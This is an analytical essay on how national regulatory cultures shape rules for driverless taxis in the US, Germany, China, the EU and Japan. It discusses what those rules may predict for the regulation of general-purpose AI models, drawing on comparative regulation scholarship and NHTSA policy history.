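# National regulatory cultures, rules for automated vehicles and what they predict for AI

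## Automated driving, general-purpose AI and the ways governments regulate them

Companies run driverless taxis in American and Chinese cities, and the governments that allow them have written different rules for them. In these taxis, an automated driving system (ADS) replaces the driver. An ADS is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision while it is switched on. Many scholars of regulation attribute such differences in rules to regulatory culture, a country's lasting habits in making, justifying and enforcing rules (some authors prefer "regulatory style"). If they are right, a country's rules for automated vehicles should help forecast how it will treat a newer technology, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots and coding agents.

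In San Francisco, an operator needs permission from two state bodies before it can charge passengers for taxi rides. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires testing with a safety driver and then without one before it will consider a permit for commercial deployment. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* puts the minimum at 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger carriers, and its decision, CPUC (2020), requires operators to hold both a carrier permit and the DMV's deployment permit before they charge passengers. In Hamburg, the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) must grant the vehicle an operating permit under national law, and the city's authorities must approve the area in which it will drive. In Shenzhen, under a city regulation of 2022, the model must appear in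 an official product catalogue, the traffic police must register the car, and the city's transport department must license the service. Operators need permission in advance in all three cities, but the cities differ in who grants it, on what evidence and under what kind of law.

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, was running driverless taxis in 13 American metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026 (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month*, 2026) and carries out more than half a million trips a week (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 1,800 at the end of July, while Baidu's Apollo Go was present in 30 cities by October (虎嗅网 [Huxiu], *小马智行*, 2026). Europe lags well behind. In September, Pony.ai began a fully driverless trial for invited passengers in Zagreb, which it describes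 as Europe's first (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). In late August, Waymo was still weeks away from mapping its first German city and testing there with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026).

### Levels, conditions and three kinds of rule

Engineers and lawmakers classify driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. At level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may warn the driver or brake in an emergency. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a level 2 system handles both, but the human keeps watching the road and remains the driver. At level 3 the system drives, and the human must take over when prompted. A level 4 system needs no human driver within set conditions. A level 5 system would need none on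 any road in any weather that a human driver could manage.

For lawyers, the important line is between levels 2 and 3, because from level 3 upwards the human no longer supervises the driving. The term ADS also applies only from level 3. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, reserves "automated vehicle" for level 4 and above in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). A driverless taxi is a level 4 vehicle.

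The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which consists of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. For example, the first driverless deployment permit that the CPUC issued, in June 2022, allowed Cruise, then the robotaxi company of General Motors, to run 30 cars on certain streets of San Francisco, at no more than 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and never in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

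A regulator can write such a list into a permit, enforce it and change it. Under California's rules of April 2026, a manufacturer needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, and each modification requires further mileage and paperwork, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. The state can also shrink the list. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department may now limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive, if public safety requires it. On 11 November 2026 the department barred Waymo from every freeway in California, after three of the company's cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 on 5 November and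 another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on 6 November. According to Popa, the bar stays until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such situations.

Three bodies of law apply to an automated car. Vehicle rules cover how manufacturers build it, including its brakes, lights and crash protection. Traffic rules cover how it behaves on the road, and liability rules determine who pays after a crash. With a human driver, the division of responsibility is fairly clear, since the manufacturer is responsible for the vehicle and the driver for the driving. The International Transport Forum (ITF) argues that an automated driving system (ADS) breaks this division because the driver has become part of the vehicle, so separate regulatory systems for drivers and vehicles no longer fit.

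Rules on traffic tickets are a small example of what governments have had to adapt for driverless cars. Police normally cite the driver of a speeding car, but California's new rules let them cite the company for a moving violation when the car has no driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Liability law also had to be adapted, and Britain and Germany had already legislated on it by 2018, according to the survey of government responses in *Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018).

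### Type approval, self-certification and the safety case

Governments enforce vehicle rules in one of two ways. Under type approval, a public authority checks and approves a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. A manufacturer with a new model for the European Union applies to the authority of one member state, such as Germany's KBA. A technical service tests the model against the common requirements, and the authority issues a certificate. The manufacturer may then sell cars of that type in every member state. A UN regulation of 2026 extends this method to automated driving systems. Under self-certification, the federal system in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority acts afterwards if it does not. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) approves no car before sale, but it can test cars already on the market,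 investigate defects and order recalls.

A recall by Waymo shows how the American route works. In the spring of 2026, its robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones. The company stopped freeway rides in May and then filed a software recall with NHTSA that covered 3,871 vehicles. But the same cars had also needed a permit from the state DMV before they could carry passengers. A country can require approval in advance at one level of government and correct problems afterwards at another, so a label such as "the American approach" may mislead unless it specifies the level of government.

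Both routes work best for requirements that a test can settle, such as whether a car stops within a set distance. No such test exists for driving in general, and the ITF warns that manufacturers may fit their systems to any fixed set of test scenarios. Some authorities therefore ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on certain streets at certain hours. That claim rests on narrower ones, for example that the brakes have a backup, the software recognises a cyclist at night and remote staff can reach a stranded car. Tests, simulations or analysis support each of these. California now asks for a safety case that addresses hardware, software and operational readiness.

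California requires a passenger car to have covered at least 100,000 miles in total before driverless commercial service, but a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. American roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary human drivers would cover 100,000 miles without killing anybody about 99.9 per cent of the time. If a fleet drives *m* miles without a death, the highest death rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*m*. To push that figure below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, reaching 250 million miles would take almost two years, and the software would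 change several times in that period.

Minor collisions are common enough to measure statistically. Waymo reported 201 in the quarter, or 6.0 per million miles. But a regulator who is mainly concerned with deaths has to rely on argument as well as statistics. The company writes that argument, and the authority needs people who can find its flaws. The ITF observes that people with these skills work mostly in the private sector, which seems to me the weakest point of the arrangement.

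### General-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. Large language models, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known kind. Regulators who already have a method for cars can reuse parts of it for these models. A developer can write a safety case for a model, release it in stages and report incidents.

The first difficulty in applying vehicle rules to a language model is that it has no operational design domain. Cruise could list the streets and hours in which its cars would operate, but the developer of a language model cannot know all of its uses at release. Customers will use it to draft contracts, tutor children or run a company's computers. An authority that approves only the model learns little about these products, but approving every product would mean reviewing many thousands of them.

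A safety check on a general-purpose model is no longer valid once a customer modifies the model. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in the car industry, where engineers fine-tune general-purpose models (train them further) for driving tasks. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so any earlier validation becomes obsolete and the engineers have to prove the finished system safe from the beginning. A car company at least knows when it has done this, but if anyone can download the weights, strangers can fine-tune the model without any authority knowing.

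Harm from general-purpose AI is also harder to measure. The ITF wants authorities to collect incident reports together with the distances vehicles covered and the environments they drove in, so that they can calculate crash rates. One can count a language model's conversations, but the total is a poor denominator for a rate of harm because it includes harmless conversations about recipes alongside any about cyberattacks.

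The difference between the two technologies is still one of degree. Ullrich and colleagues do not expect formal proofs of safety for complex driving systems at this stage either, because the systems' behaviour depends on data that nobody can fully specify. The cars that entered the closure on US 101 were on a type of road where the company was then allowed to operate. A list of permitted conditions limits where and when a car drives, but does much less to limit what it may encounter there.

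### Five features of a regulatory style

This section compares countries on five features that apply to both cars and AI models, so that the two technologies are measured the same way.

- Timing: whether authorities act before sale or after it. European type approval comes before, and Waymo's recall came after.
- Form: whether the government uses a statute, a binding rule or guidance, which is official advice that binds nobody in law. Britain's 2015 code of practice for testing automated vehicles had no legal status, as Taeihagh and Lim note.
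- Forum: who settles disputes, for instance a court, an agency or a committee. In August 2023 a state commission decided whether Cruise and Waymo could charge fares in San Francisco, as CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* records.
- Level of government: in the United States the federal government traditionally sets vehicle standards, and the states license drivers.
- Justification: the kind of argument that convinces. A company may win over one government with crash rates below those of human drivers, and another only with the agreement of an expert committee.

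The question is whether each country's earlier regulatory habits explain its position on these five features in its rules on automated driving, and whether the same habits show in its rules on general-purpose AI. Theories of regulatory culture mostly predict yes to both, though they differ on which habits matter.

Early evidence gives little support to theories of national regulatory style. Taeihagh and Lim surveyed government responses to automated vehicles in 2018 and found that most governments had avoided stringent measures and that most responses were non-binding. They classed the United States, Britain, Australia and China together as countries with light safety controls. The responses at that date mainly reflected caution about scaring off an industry, rather than distinct national styles. National habits may show only once a government writes binding rules, which few had done by then,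 or they may never have been as strong as the theories suppose.

Differences between countries may come from existing vehicle law rather than regulatory culture, a possibility that matters more for AI than for cars. Type approval and self-certification are decades older than driverless taxis, so a European official who demands approval before sale may be applying existing law rather than following a cultural preference. If inherited law explains the differences, they should fade for general-purpose AI, for which no country had a comparable body of law, but they should reappear there if regulatory habits explain them.

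## What theories of regulatory culture say and predict

If habits shape a country's rules more than inherited law does, something must keep those habits in place when technology changes. Scholars have looked for an explanation in relations between officials and business, in political institutions, and in how the public tests experts' claims. Their evidence comes mostly from older subjects such as factory smoke, chemicals and embryo research. Rules on driverless taxis are a useful test because they did not exist when scholars developed the theories.

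### Business, officials and courts

The political scientist David Vogel compared pollution control in Britain and the United States in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986). *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, Kagan's 1988 review of the book, describes how both countries passed far-reaching pollution laws but applied them in opposite ways. American law set detailed nationwide limits and fixed deadlines, and a firm that exceeded the limits risked fines of up to $25,000 a day. British statutes were short and general. The Alkali Inspectorate, Britain's chief air pollution agency, usually chose its "presumptive limits" after private talks with the companies' technical staff, and prosecutions were almost unknown. Vogel found no clear evidence that either country's policies worked better.

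Vogel traced the difference largely to the standing of business. British industrialists wanted to be accepted as gentlemen and tended to defer to civil servants from Oxford and Cambridge, and the British public had little distrust of large companies. American executives looked down on officials, and the American public doubted that officials could resist corporate pressure. Environmental campaigners in the United States therefore demanded strict deadlines, heavy penalties and the right to sue. Either style can sustain itself. Moderate demands lead firms to cooperate, which gives officials little reason to demand more, while harsh demands provoke resistance that seems to justify harsher ones.

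Kagan, also a political scientist, accepted the description but doubted that mistrust of big business explained the American style, since it cannot account for Americans also going to court over school discipline, police searches and prison conditions. The style also varied within a single agency. Federal strip mine inspectors issued far more citations in the Appalachians, where they dealt with many small firms, than on the western plains, where they dealt with a few large ones. The style was also recent. For some eighty years before the late 1960s, state and local officials had mostly regulated pollution and workplace safety by cooperation. Then well-funded environmental and consumer groups appeared, and legislators who built careers on such causes wrote strict, enforceable rules into federal law.

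Kagan therefore looks to political structure for an explanation. The American Constitution sets the legislature against the executive, parties cannot discipline their members, and courts are open to novel claims. Each side in a dispute fears that its opponents will control the agency, so each wants detailed rules and the right to challenge officials in court. The best evidence in the review is a study of job-safety enforcement in fifty state-level agencies. Accident rates had some influence on how many serious citations and heavy fines an agency issued, but the number of safety complaints, a sign of organised labour's strength in the state, mattered most.

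Kagan calls the resulting style adversarial legalism. In *Regulatory Encounters*, Kagan and Axelrad define it by two features. Opponents readily invoke formal rights, penalties and lawsuits, and the parties and their lawyers, rather than judges or officials, control the argument and the evidence. It differs from bureaucratic legalism, in which a central authority applies uniform rules, and from the informal methods of negotiation and expert judgement. Asbestos compensation shows how much these methods can differ. In the 1970s and 1980s Dutch workers suffered asbestos diseases at five to ten times the American rate, but they filed fewer than ten lawsuits against employers between 1981 and 1991 because a public fund compensated them. Americans had filed an estimated 200,000 claims by 1992.

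*Regulatory Encounters* measured the burden of this style by following ten multinational enterprises, each of which did the same kind of business in the United States and in at least one other rich democracy. With some exceptions, the companies faced much higher costs and longer delays in America, often without better protection for the public. Unlike most comparisons of countries, this one holds the type of business constant. However, it covers only large firms, which have strong reasons to obey the law anywhere.

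Japan is usually contrasted with the United States. Its ministries have strong authority over firms, but they consult business leaders closely and seldom go to court against them. Kagan (2000), in *Introduction*, which opens a set of articles on the two countries, concludes that Japan's informal style controls pollution and workplace hazards in larger firms as well as the American style does, and more cheaply. It appears to work less well where elites must change their own attitudes, as with equality for women at work, and in finance it has led officials to defer too much to business.

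Kagan's mechanism is a reason to expect the American style of regulation to carry over from cars to AI, since the separation of powers applies to both. But Kagan stresses that a permeable political system lets opponents of legalism win too, which limits forecasts based on political structure.

### How a public tests expert claims

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, focuses on knowledge instead of lawsuits. In *Designs on Nature* (2005) she introduced the term civic epistemology, which she explains in *Civic Epistemologies* as the ways a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge to make decisions. These expectations differ between cultures, so an argument that satisfies Americans may leave Germans unconvinced, even if both have the same data.

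*In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) applies the idea to four issues in the United States, Britain and Germany: abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. Fertility treatment is a good example. In the United States, private clinics largely decided which embryo tests to sell, and courts settled the resulting disputes, such as who counts as the mother when one woman carries another's embryo. Britain set up an expert body in 1990 to license and monitor every clinic. A German law of the same year banned surrogacy and forbade doctors to create more embryos than they would implant, with a maximum of three. Because this limit prevents spare embryos, it also prevents disputes over them.

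Rules for genetically modified crops showed a similar contrast. A 1986 White House policy placed the crops under existing American laws, on the ground that genetic modification extended older techniques. A 2004 German statute restricted the planted area, created a national register and made growers pay for contaminating a neighbour's fields. Britain was permissive at first, but its public lost faith in official experts in 1996, when their prediction that "mad cow" disease would not infect people proved wrong. The government then appointed a broader advisory commission, held a national debate and judged crops case by case.

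Jasanoff describes the American pattern as innovation under market discipline, with decentralised norms and complaints that go to court afterwards. In Britain, experts decide within limits set by parliament, and controversies end in consensus. In Germany, the law sets the boundaries in advance and leaves officials little discretion. Jasanoff calls things that cross settled boundaries "monsters", which America encourages, Britain permits and Germany forbids. A driverless car fits this description because it erases the legal line between vehicle and driver.

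The countries also differ in the kinds of evidence they find persuasive. Jasanoff, in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, finds that American agencies prefer numbers, such as estimates of cancer cases or of costs and benefits, partly because a court may strike down a decision that looks arbitrary. European officials rely more on qualitative judgement. American advisory panels stress technical competence and independence, while panels elsewhere often include representatives of industry, labour and other groups to represent the people affected by their advice. These habits last because institutions teach people what a convincing public argument looks like, and people then interpret the next unfamiliar technology in the same way.

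One of the four cases fits Jasanoff's theory badly. She describes America as encouraging novelties such as embryonic stem cell research, but in 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for it. Jasanoff attributes the restriction to coalition politics, since Bush needed the support of abortion opponents. She may well be right, but a theory is hard to refute if awkward cases can be explained afterward as ordinary politics.

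### Administrative routines and Chinese experiments

None of these works covers China. The literature on policy styles, which compares how governments routinely handle problems of all kinds, comes closer. In *Policy Styles in Western Europe* (1982), Jeremy Richardson and colleagues sorted countries by whether governments anticipate problems or react to them, and whether they seek agreement with organised interests or impose decisions. On this view, a style lasts because officials and interest groups keep using procedures they know. Michael Howlett and Jale Tosun's collection *Policy Styles and Policy-Making* (2019) extends the approach beyond Western Europe and includes chapters on Chinese experimentalism and on how the German style has changed.

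In 2008 the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave the best-known account of the Chinese method, which he called "experimentation under hierarchy". Central leaders set a broad aim and let selected localities try ways of reaching it. The centre turns successful trials into national policy, and the damage from failed ones stays local. Heilmann traced the practice to the Communist Party's rural bases before 1949, where cadres tried land reform in a few villages before extending it. Local officials have reason to volunteer because a successful model brings central attention. The special economic zone that made Shenzhen rich is one product of the method.

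This theory concerns the order in which rules appear and the level of government that writes them. It is less useful for predicting strictness, because a city can run a very cautious trial or a very loose one. The German chapter raises a different problem, which is that studies from the 1980s may be a poor guide to German law in the 2020s if a national style can change within a generation.

### The dispute over precaution

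The theories described so far mainly concern how governments regulate, not how strictly. The dispute over strictness is about precaution, which means restricting a product before anyone has proved that it does harm. Precaution is a founding principle of German environmental law and later spread into European policy, including the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

Vogel (2012) argued in *The Politics of Precaution* that the United States usually had stricter rules than Europe on health, safety and the environment until about 1990, and that Europe usually had the stricter rules afterwards. In a post for the LSE, Vogel cited farm biotechnology, greenhouse gases and chemical testing as examples. Vogel attributed the reversal to shifts in public opinion, the preferences of political leaders and the criteria for judging policy. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of the book, the change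 also divided the United States internally, since some progressive states adopted rules like Europe's.

Jonathan Wiener and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011). They objected that scholars who pick prominent cases cannot know whether those cases are typical, so the team drew a random sample instead. As Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) describe in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, the team gathered 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic work on how people perceive danger, merged duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers independently scored each risk +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equal or they could not tell. They settled differences by discussion and gave less weight to scores in which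 they had little confidence.

Europe and the United States scored as equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks. Europe was stricter throughout on 11 and the United States on 9, while 12 followed no simple pattern. Another 21 moved towards greater European strictness and 14 towards greater American strictness. Only five went through the full reversal that Vogel described.

The average changed little between the first five years and the last five, with the weighted score rising by only 0.06 towards Europe. A risk that switches from being regulated more strictly in America to more strictly in Europe moves from −1 to +1, so this rise is equivalent to 3 per cent of risks switching completely. The unweighted score rose by 0.12, equivalent to 6 per cent.

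Vogel replied that the claim concerned important risks caused by business. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues answered in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that business causes at least 80 of the 100 risks, and that the five reversals make up only 6 per cent of those. They added that tobacco and fine particles in the air, arguably the deadliest risks in either book, had both come under stricter American rules since 1990.

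The sample is strong evidence against a general reversal, but it has weaknesses. Researchers found no information on 12 of the 33 "equal" risks and scored them as ties. They compared rules as announced and did not study enforcement. They also gave every risk the same weight, so genetically modified food counts the same as an obscure workplace hazard. Vogel could be wrong about the typical risk but right about conspicuous new technologies, such as driverless cars and general-purpose AI. Neither book settles that narrower claim, because Vogel did not sample conspicuous technologies at random and Wiener's team did not analyze them separately.

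Caution also varies within a country from one technology to the next. *Regulatory diversity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that in the early years of biotechnology Americans accepted modified crops but were uneasy about embryonic stem cells, while Europeans tended towards the opposite. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, concluded that precaution depends more on the particular risk than on national regimes. By 2012 Vogel agreed with Wiener's team that fixed national cultures of risk cannot explain the record, and argued that Europe had adopted much of what the 1986 book called the American style. How strictly a country regulates cars is therefore weak evidence of how strictly it will regulate AI. Its procedures may be better evidence, because courts, ministries and parliaments change more slowly than public fears.

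### Circular reasoning and how to avoid it

If an observer attributes a detailed German statute on driverless cars to a German taste for legal clarity, and the only evidence of that taste is the statute, the explanation cannot be proved wrong. A different law would have been taken as evidence of a different taste. Jasanoff acknowledges a related complaint, that "political culture" is merely a label for whatever other explanations do not account for.

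Kagan points out that Vogel's 1986 book describes causation in both directions within a single paragraph. It says that each country's business community gets the regulation it deserves, which implies that firms' behaviour causes the regulatory style, and that officials get the response they deserve, which implies that the style causes firms' behaviour. Both may be true, but then a researcher who observes hostile firms and harsh rules together cannot tell which came first.

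The word "style" can make a description look like an explanation. *Style Matters* (Coglianese, 2017) treats the study of style as the analysis of patterns. Its examples include a country's legal system, a company's management, a litigator who plays "hardball" and an inspector who goes by the book. A stable pattern allows a forecast, but identifying it does not explain it. Saying that American regulators sue because America has a litigious style explains nothing without an account of the institutions or incentives that produce the lawsuits.

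The remedy is to make the prediction before looking at the case. Lodge (2011) did this in *Risk, Regulation and Crisis* for food scandals between 2006 and 2009, including contaminated spinach and peanuts in the United States and spoiled meat in Germany and Denmark. If national patterns held, Germans should have called for tighter federal control, Danes for shared information and professional cooperation, and Americans for consumer information, product recalls and self-regulation. Lodge tested this prediction against two others, that politicians everywhere turn to tougher controls under pressure and that governments everywhere favour self-regulation under supervision. The test used 508 demands for action from German newspapers, 406 from American ones and 261 from Danish ones.

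Calls for top-down control were the most common in all three countries, so public arguments did not differ by country as predicted. The governments' responses varied more, but they matched the newspaper arguments only loosely. A handful of scandals cannot refute the theories, and Lodge concedes that the national stereotypes are contested. Still, the study suggests that a crisis can push different countries towards the same demands, which may also happen after crises involving driverless cars or AI models.

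A second safeguard is to gather evidence of culture from sources other than the rules in question. Jasanoff's *Comparative Studies* lists court decisions, news reports, cartoons, interviews and archives as well as policy documents. For cars and AI, the simplest independent evidence is the older research on pollution, chemicals and biotechnology. The predictions below draw only on that research and on Heilmann's work on Chinese policy-making.

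### Predictions for five jurisdictions

The theories conflict most openly over the United States. Vogel's 1986 book and Kagan's work imply detailed, binding rules, while Jasanoff's work implies a permissive start under existing law, with courts dealing with problems afterwards. *Exceptional Regulation* (Melnick 1986) contrasts the findings of Vogel and others with an older tradition that stresses attachment to free markets and distrust of large government. That tradition also implies few rules. Kagan's mechanism partly resolves the conflict. Detailed federal rules appear only when organised groups are strong enough to push them through Congress, and otherwise the same fragmented system produces lawsuits and a patchwork of state law. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, so the safer predictions concern courts and the division of authority.

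Kagan and Jasanoff also differ on Germany. Kagan groups it with other European countries whose officials negotiate with industry and limit the role of lawyers. Jasanoff expects a strict statute that leaves officials little discretion. Both could be right if ministries negotiate the statute's text with manufacturers before parliament passes it. Guidance without a statute would count against Jasanoff, and frequent lawsuits by manufacturers would count against Kagan.

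Vogel's later work predicts that the European Union will restrict products in advance, whereas Wiener's team would expect this to depend on the product. The 1986 book adds a reason to expect binding, uniform rules, which is that member states want assurance that officials elsewhere do not favour their own industries. AI is a better test of Vogel's prediction than automated vehicles, because type approval already explains why cars need permission in advance. Kagan's prediction of few lawsuits is doubtful for the Union, since European executives were already complaining of more formal procedures in Brussels when *Regulatory Encounters* appeared.

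The Chinese prediction fails if a detailed national law comes before local trials, and the Japanese one fails if companies and ministries regularly face each other in court. The table has no timing entry for Japan because Kagan's comparisons concern the manner of regulation and give no firm reason to expect regulators to act before sale rather than after. Theories disagree on the cells marked "disputed."

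| | Timing | Form | Forum | Level of government | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Jasanoff: mostly after release | Disputed. Kagan and Axelrad: detailed binding rules. Jasanoff: existing law, few new rules | Kagan and Axelrad: courts | Kagan and Axelrad: split among federal, state and local bodies | Jasanoff: numerical estimates of risk and benefit |
| European Union | Disputed. Vogel: before sale. Wiener and colleagues: depends on the risk | Vogel's 1986 book: uniform binding rules | Kagan and Axelrad: negotiation, few lawsuits | Vogel's 1986 book: the Union | Jasanoff: qualitative judgement of uncertain harm |
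| Germany | Jasanoff: before release | Disputed. Jasanoff: strict statute. Kagan and Axelrad: informal cooperation | Disputed. Jasanoff: parliament. Kagan and Axelrad: talks between officials and industry | Jasanoff: national | Jasanoff: reasoning from legal and ethical principle |
| China | Heilmann: local trial before national permission | Heilmann: provisional local rules, then national law | Heilmann: higher officials | Heilmann: local, under central direction | Heilmann: results of the trials |
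| Japan | No clear prediction | Kagan: informal guidance | Kagan and Axelrad: negotiation with the ministry | Kagan and Axelrad: national | Kagan and Axelrad: expert and political judgement after consulting business |

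## Enforcement after the fact in the United States

Congress set up the American system of self-certification and recalls in 1966. Under this system, a driverless car can go on sale without federal approval, provided it still has the ordinary equipment of a car.

### How a driverless car becomes legal

Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements for equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags. The standards do not cover the quality of the driving, because their drafters assumed that a licensed human would do it. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), NHTSA acknowledged that a conventionally designed car that met the standards faced "no specific federal legal barrier" to sale, even if software drove it. This is still the case, so Waymo needs no federal permission to run its robotaxis, which have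 steering wheels and pedals that passengers never use.

A car without pedals or a steering wheel cannot meet every standard, because some are written for cars with a driver's controls. Its manufacturer must apply for a temporary exemption, which by statute covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. NHTSA (2026) set out the procedure when it received an application from Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. The agency publishes the application, takes public comments (for 30 days in this case), and then publishes its reasons for granting or refusing the exemption.

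Zoox's car has two benches that face each other and no controls for a driver. In 2022 the company certified that the car met the federal standards, and NHTSA began investigating that claim. According to the trade site Just Auto, the agency closed the inquiry in 2025 when it granted an exemption for demonstration vehicles, on condition that Zoox remove or conceal any claim of full compliance. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA granted a two-year commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. Its legal ground was that enforcing the standards would keep a car off the market that was at least as safe overall as one that complied (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars a year, or 5,000 in total. It still needs two state permits before it can charge fares in California, according to InsideEVs.

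The exemption lets NHTSA supervise the scope of Zoox's driving, a power it lacks over most robotaxi companies. Zoox must operate under "Operational Authorizations", which the agency can widen as the software improves. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Donelson, treats such conditions as the emerging federal model. For now, a Zoox needs this authorization because it has no steering wheel, while a Waymo doing the same work on the same streets does not need it.

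NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the agency proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that companies may not need individual exemptions once this work is finished. Federal officials would then lose their only chance to set conditions on a robotaxi's operation in advance, unless a standard for driving replaces the exemptions.

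Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin, Texas, without going through the exemption process, and NHTSA was investigating by September 2026. This account comes from Techdirt, a technology blog that is openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. It quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who took the inquiry as a sign that the agency was "super frustrated" with Tesla. Under type approval, an authority would have decided whether to approve the car before it reached the road.

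Once a car is in use, NHTSA relies on its power to act against any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers it. Investigators usually begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they collect crash reports and question the company. If the problem looks real, they move to an engineering analysis. The agency can then order a recall, but companies nearly always file one first. For an ADS the remedy is usually new software, as in Waymo's recall over construction zones.

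NHTSA sometimes sends a letter before it turns to enforcement. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to driverless-car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. The letter set no standard and named no company (Fischer 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*). NHTSA asked developers to bring solutions to meetings it planned to schedule by the end of the month, and threatened enforcement against any that failed to act.

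### Ten years of guidance

Since 2016 the federal government has issued a series of general policies on automated vehicles, and none of them has bound a manufacturer.

In its 2016 policy, NHTSA asked companies to send it a safety assessment letter for each automated system before the system went onto public roads. The letter would cover 15 areas, including cybersecurity, crash protection, the operational design domain and how the car responds when the system fails. For each area, a company official would tick "meets", "does not meet" or "not applicable", and sign. NHTSA called the guidance "not mandatory" but left open turning parts of it into rules. It also discussed new powers Congress might grant it, including the power to approve vehicles before sale, as aviation authorities do with aircraft.

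Ethics was the eleventh area. In one example, a double-parked vehicle blocks a lane, and a car can proceed only by illegally crossing a double yellow line. NHTSA also considered cases in which a car can protect one person only at another's expense. It wanted companies to make such choices deliberately, and to develop the algorithms openly with advice from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

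The Trump administration replaced this policy a year later with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which cut the 15 areas to 12 and which the agency called "entirely voluntary". Companies could publish a self-assessment instead of writing to the agency. NHTSA told the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal paperwork, that it had removed ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification from the list. Ethics appears only in an endnote, where the agency still calls privacy and ethics important matters for companies to consider. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, arguing that nobody agrees on the right ethical framework for these systems.

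The next two versions came from NHTSA's parent, the U.S. Department of Transportation, and concerned governments more than manufacturers. *Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018) urged states and cities to remove incompatible rules. It also withdrew recognition from ten official proving grounds, which the Obama administration had named on its last full day in office. *AV 4.0* (2020) listed ten principles for the federal government's own approach, on matters such as protecting users and communities.

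In April 2025 the U.S. Department of Transportation announced a framework with three principles: safety of current operations, fewer regulatory barriers, and commercial deployment. The department's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Automated Vehicle Framework* (2025), set out the first measures, which simplified crash reporting and opened to American-built vehicles a programme of quick exemptions that had previously covered only imported ones.

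The U.S. Department of Transportation's National Strategy of 3 September 2026, *America Leads* (2026), supersedes the earlier policy statements and adds a fourth goal, helping automated vehicles cross state lines without difficulty. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, stresses that the strategy creates no new obligations and leaves the states' powers alone. The strategy is important because it announces binding rules, above all one on driving competence.

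That rule is RIN 2127-AM99 in the Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of rules in preparation. NHTSA plans first to ask the public how it should assess the performance of an ADS. Eventually it expects to define competences that officials can check with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The agency had already consulted on a safety framework in December 2020, when its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledged that earlier notices had dealt mainly with vehicle design rather than ADS performance. In July 2026 it also set up a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE to gather data for the standard.

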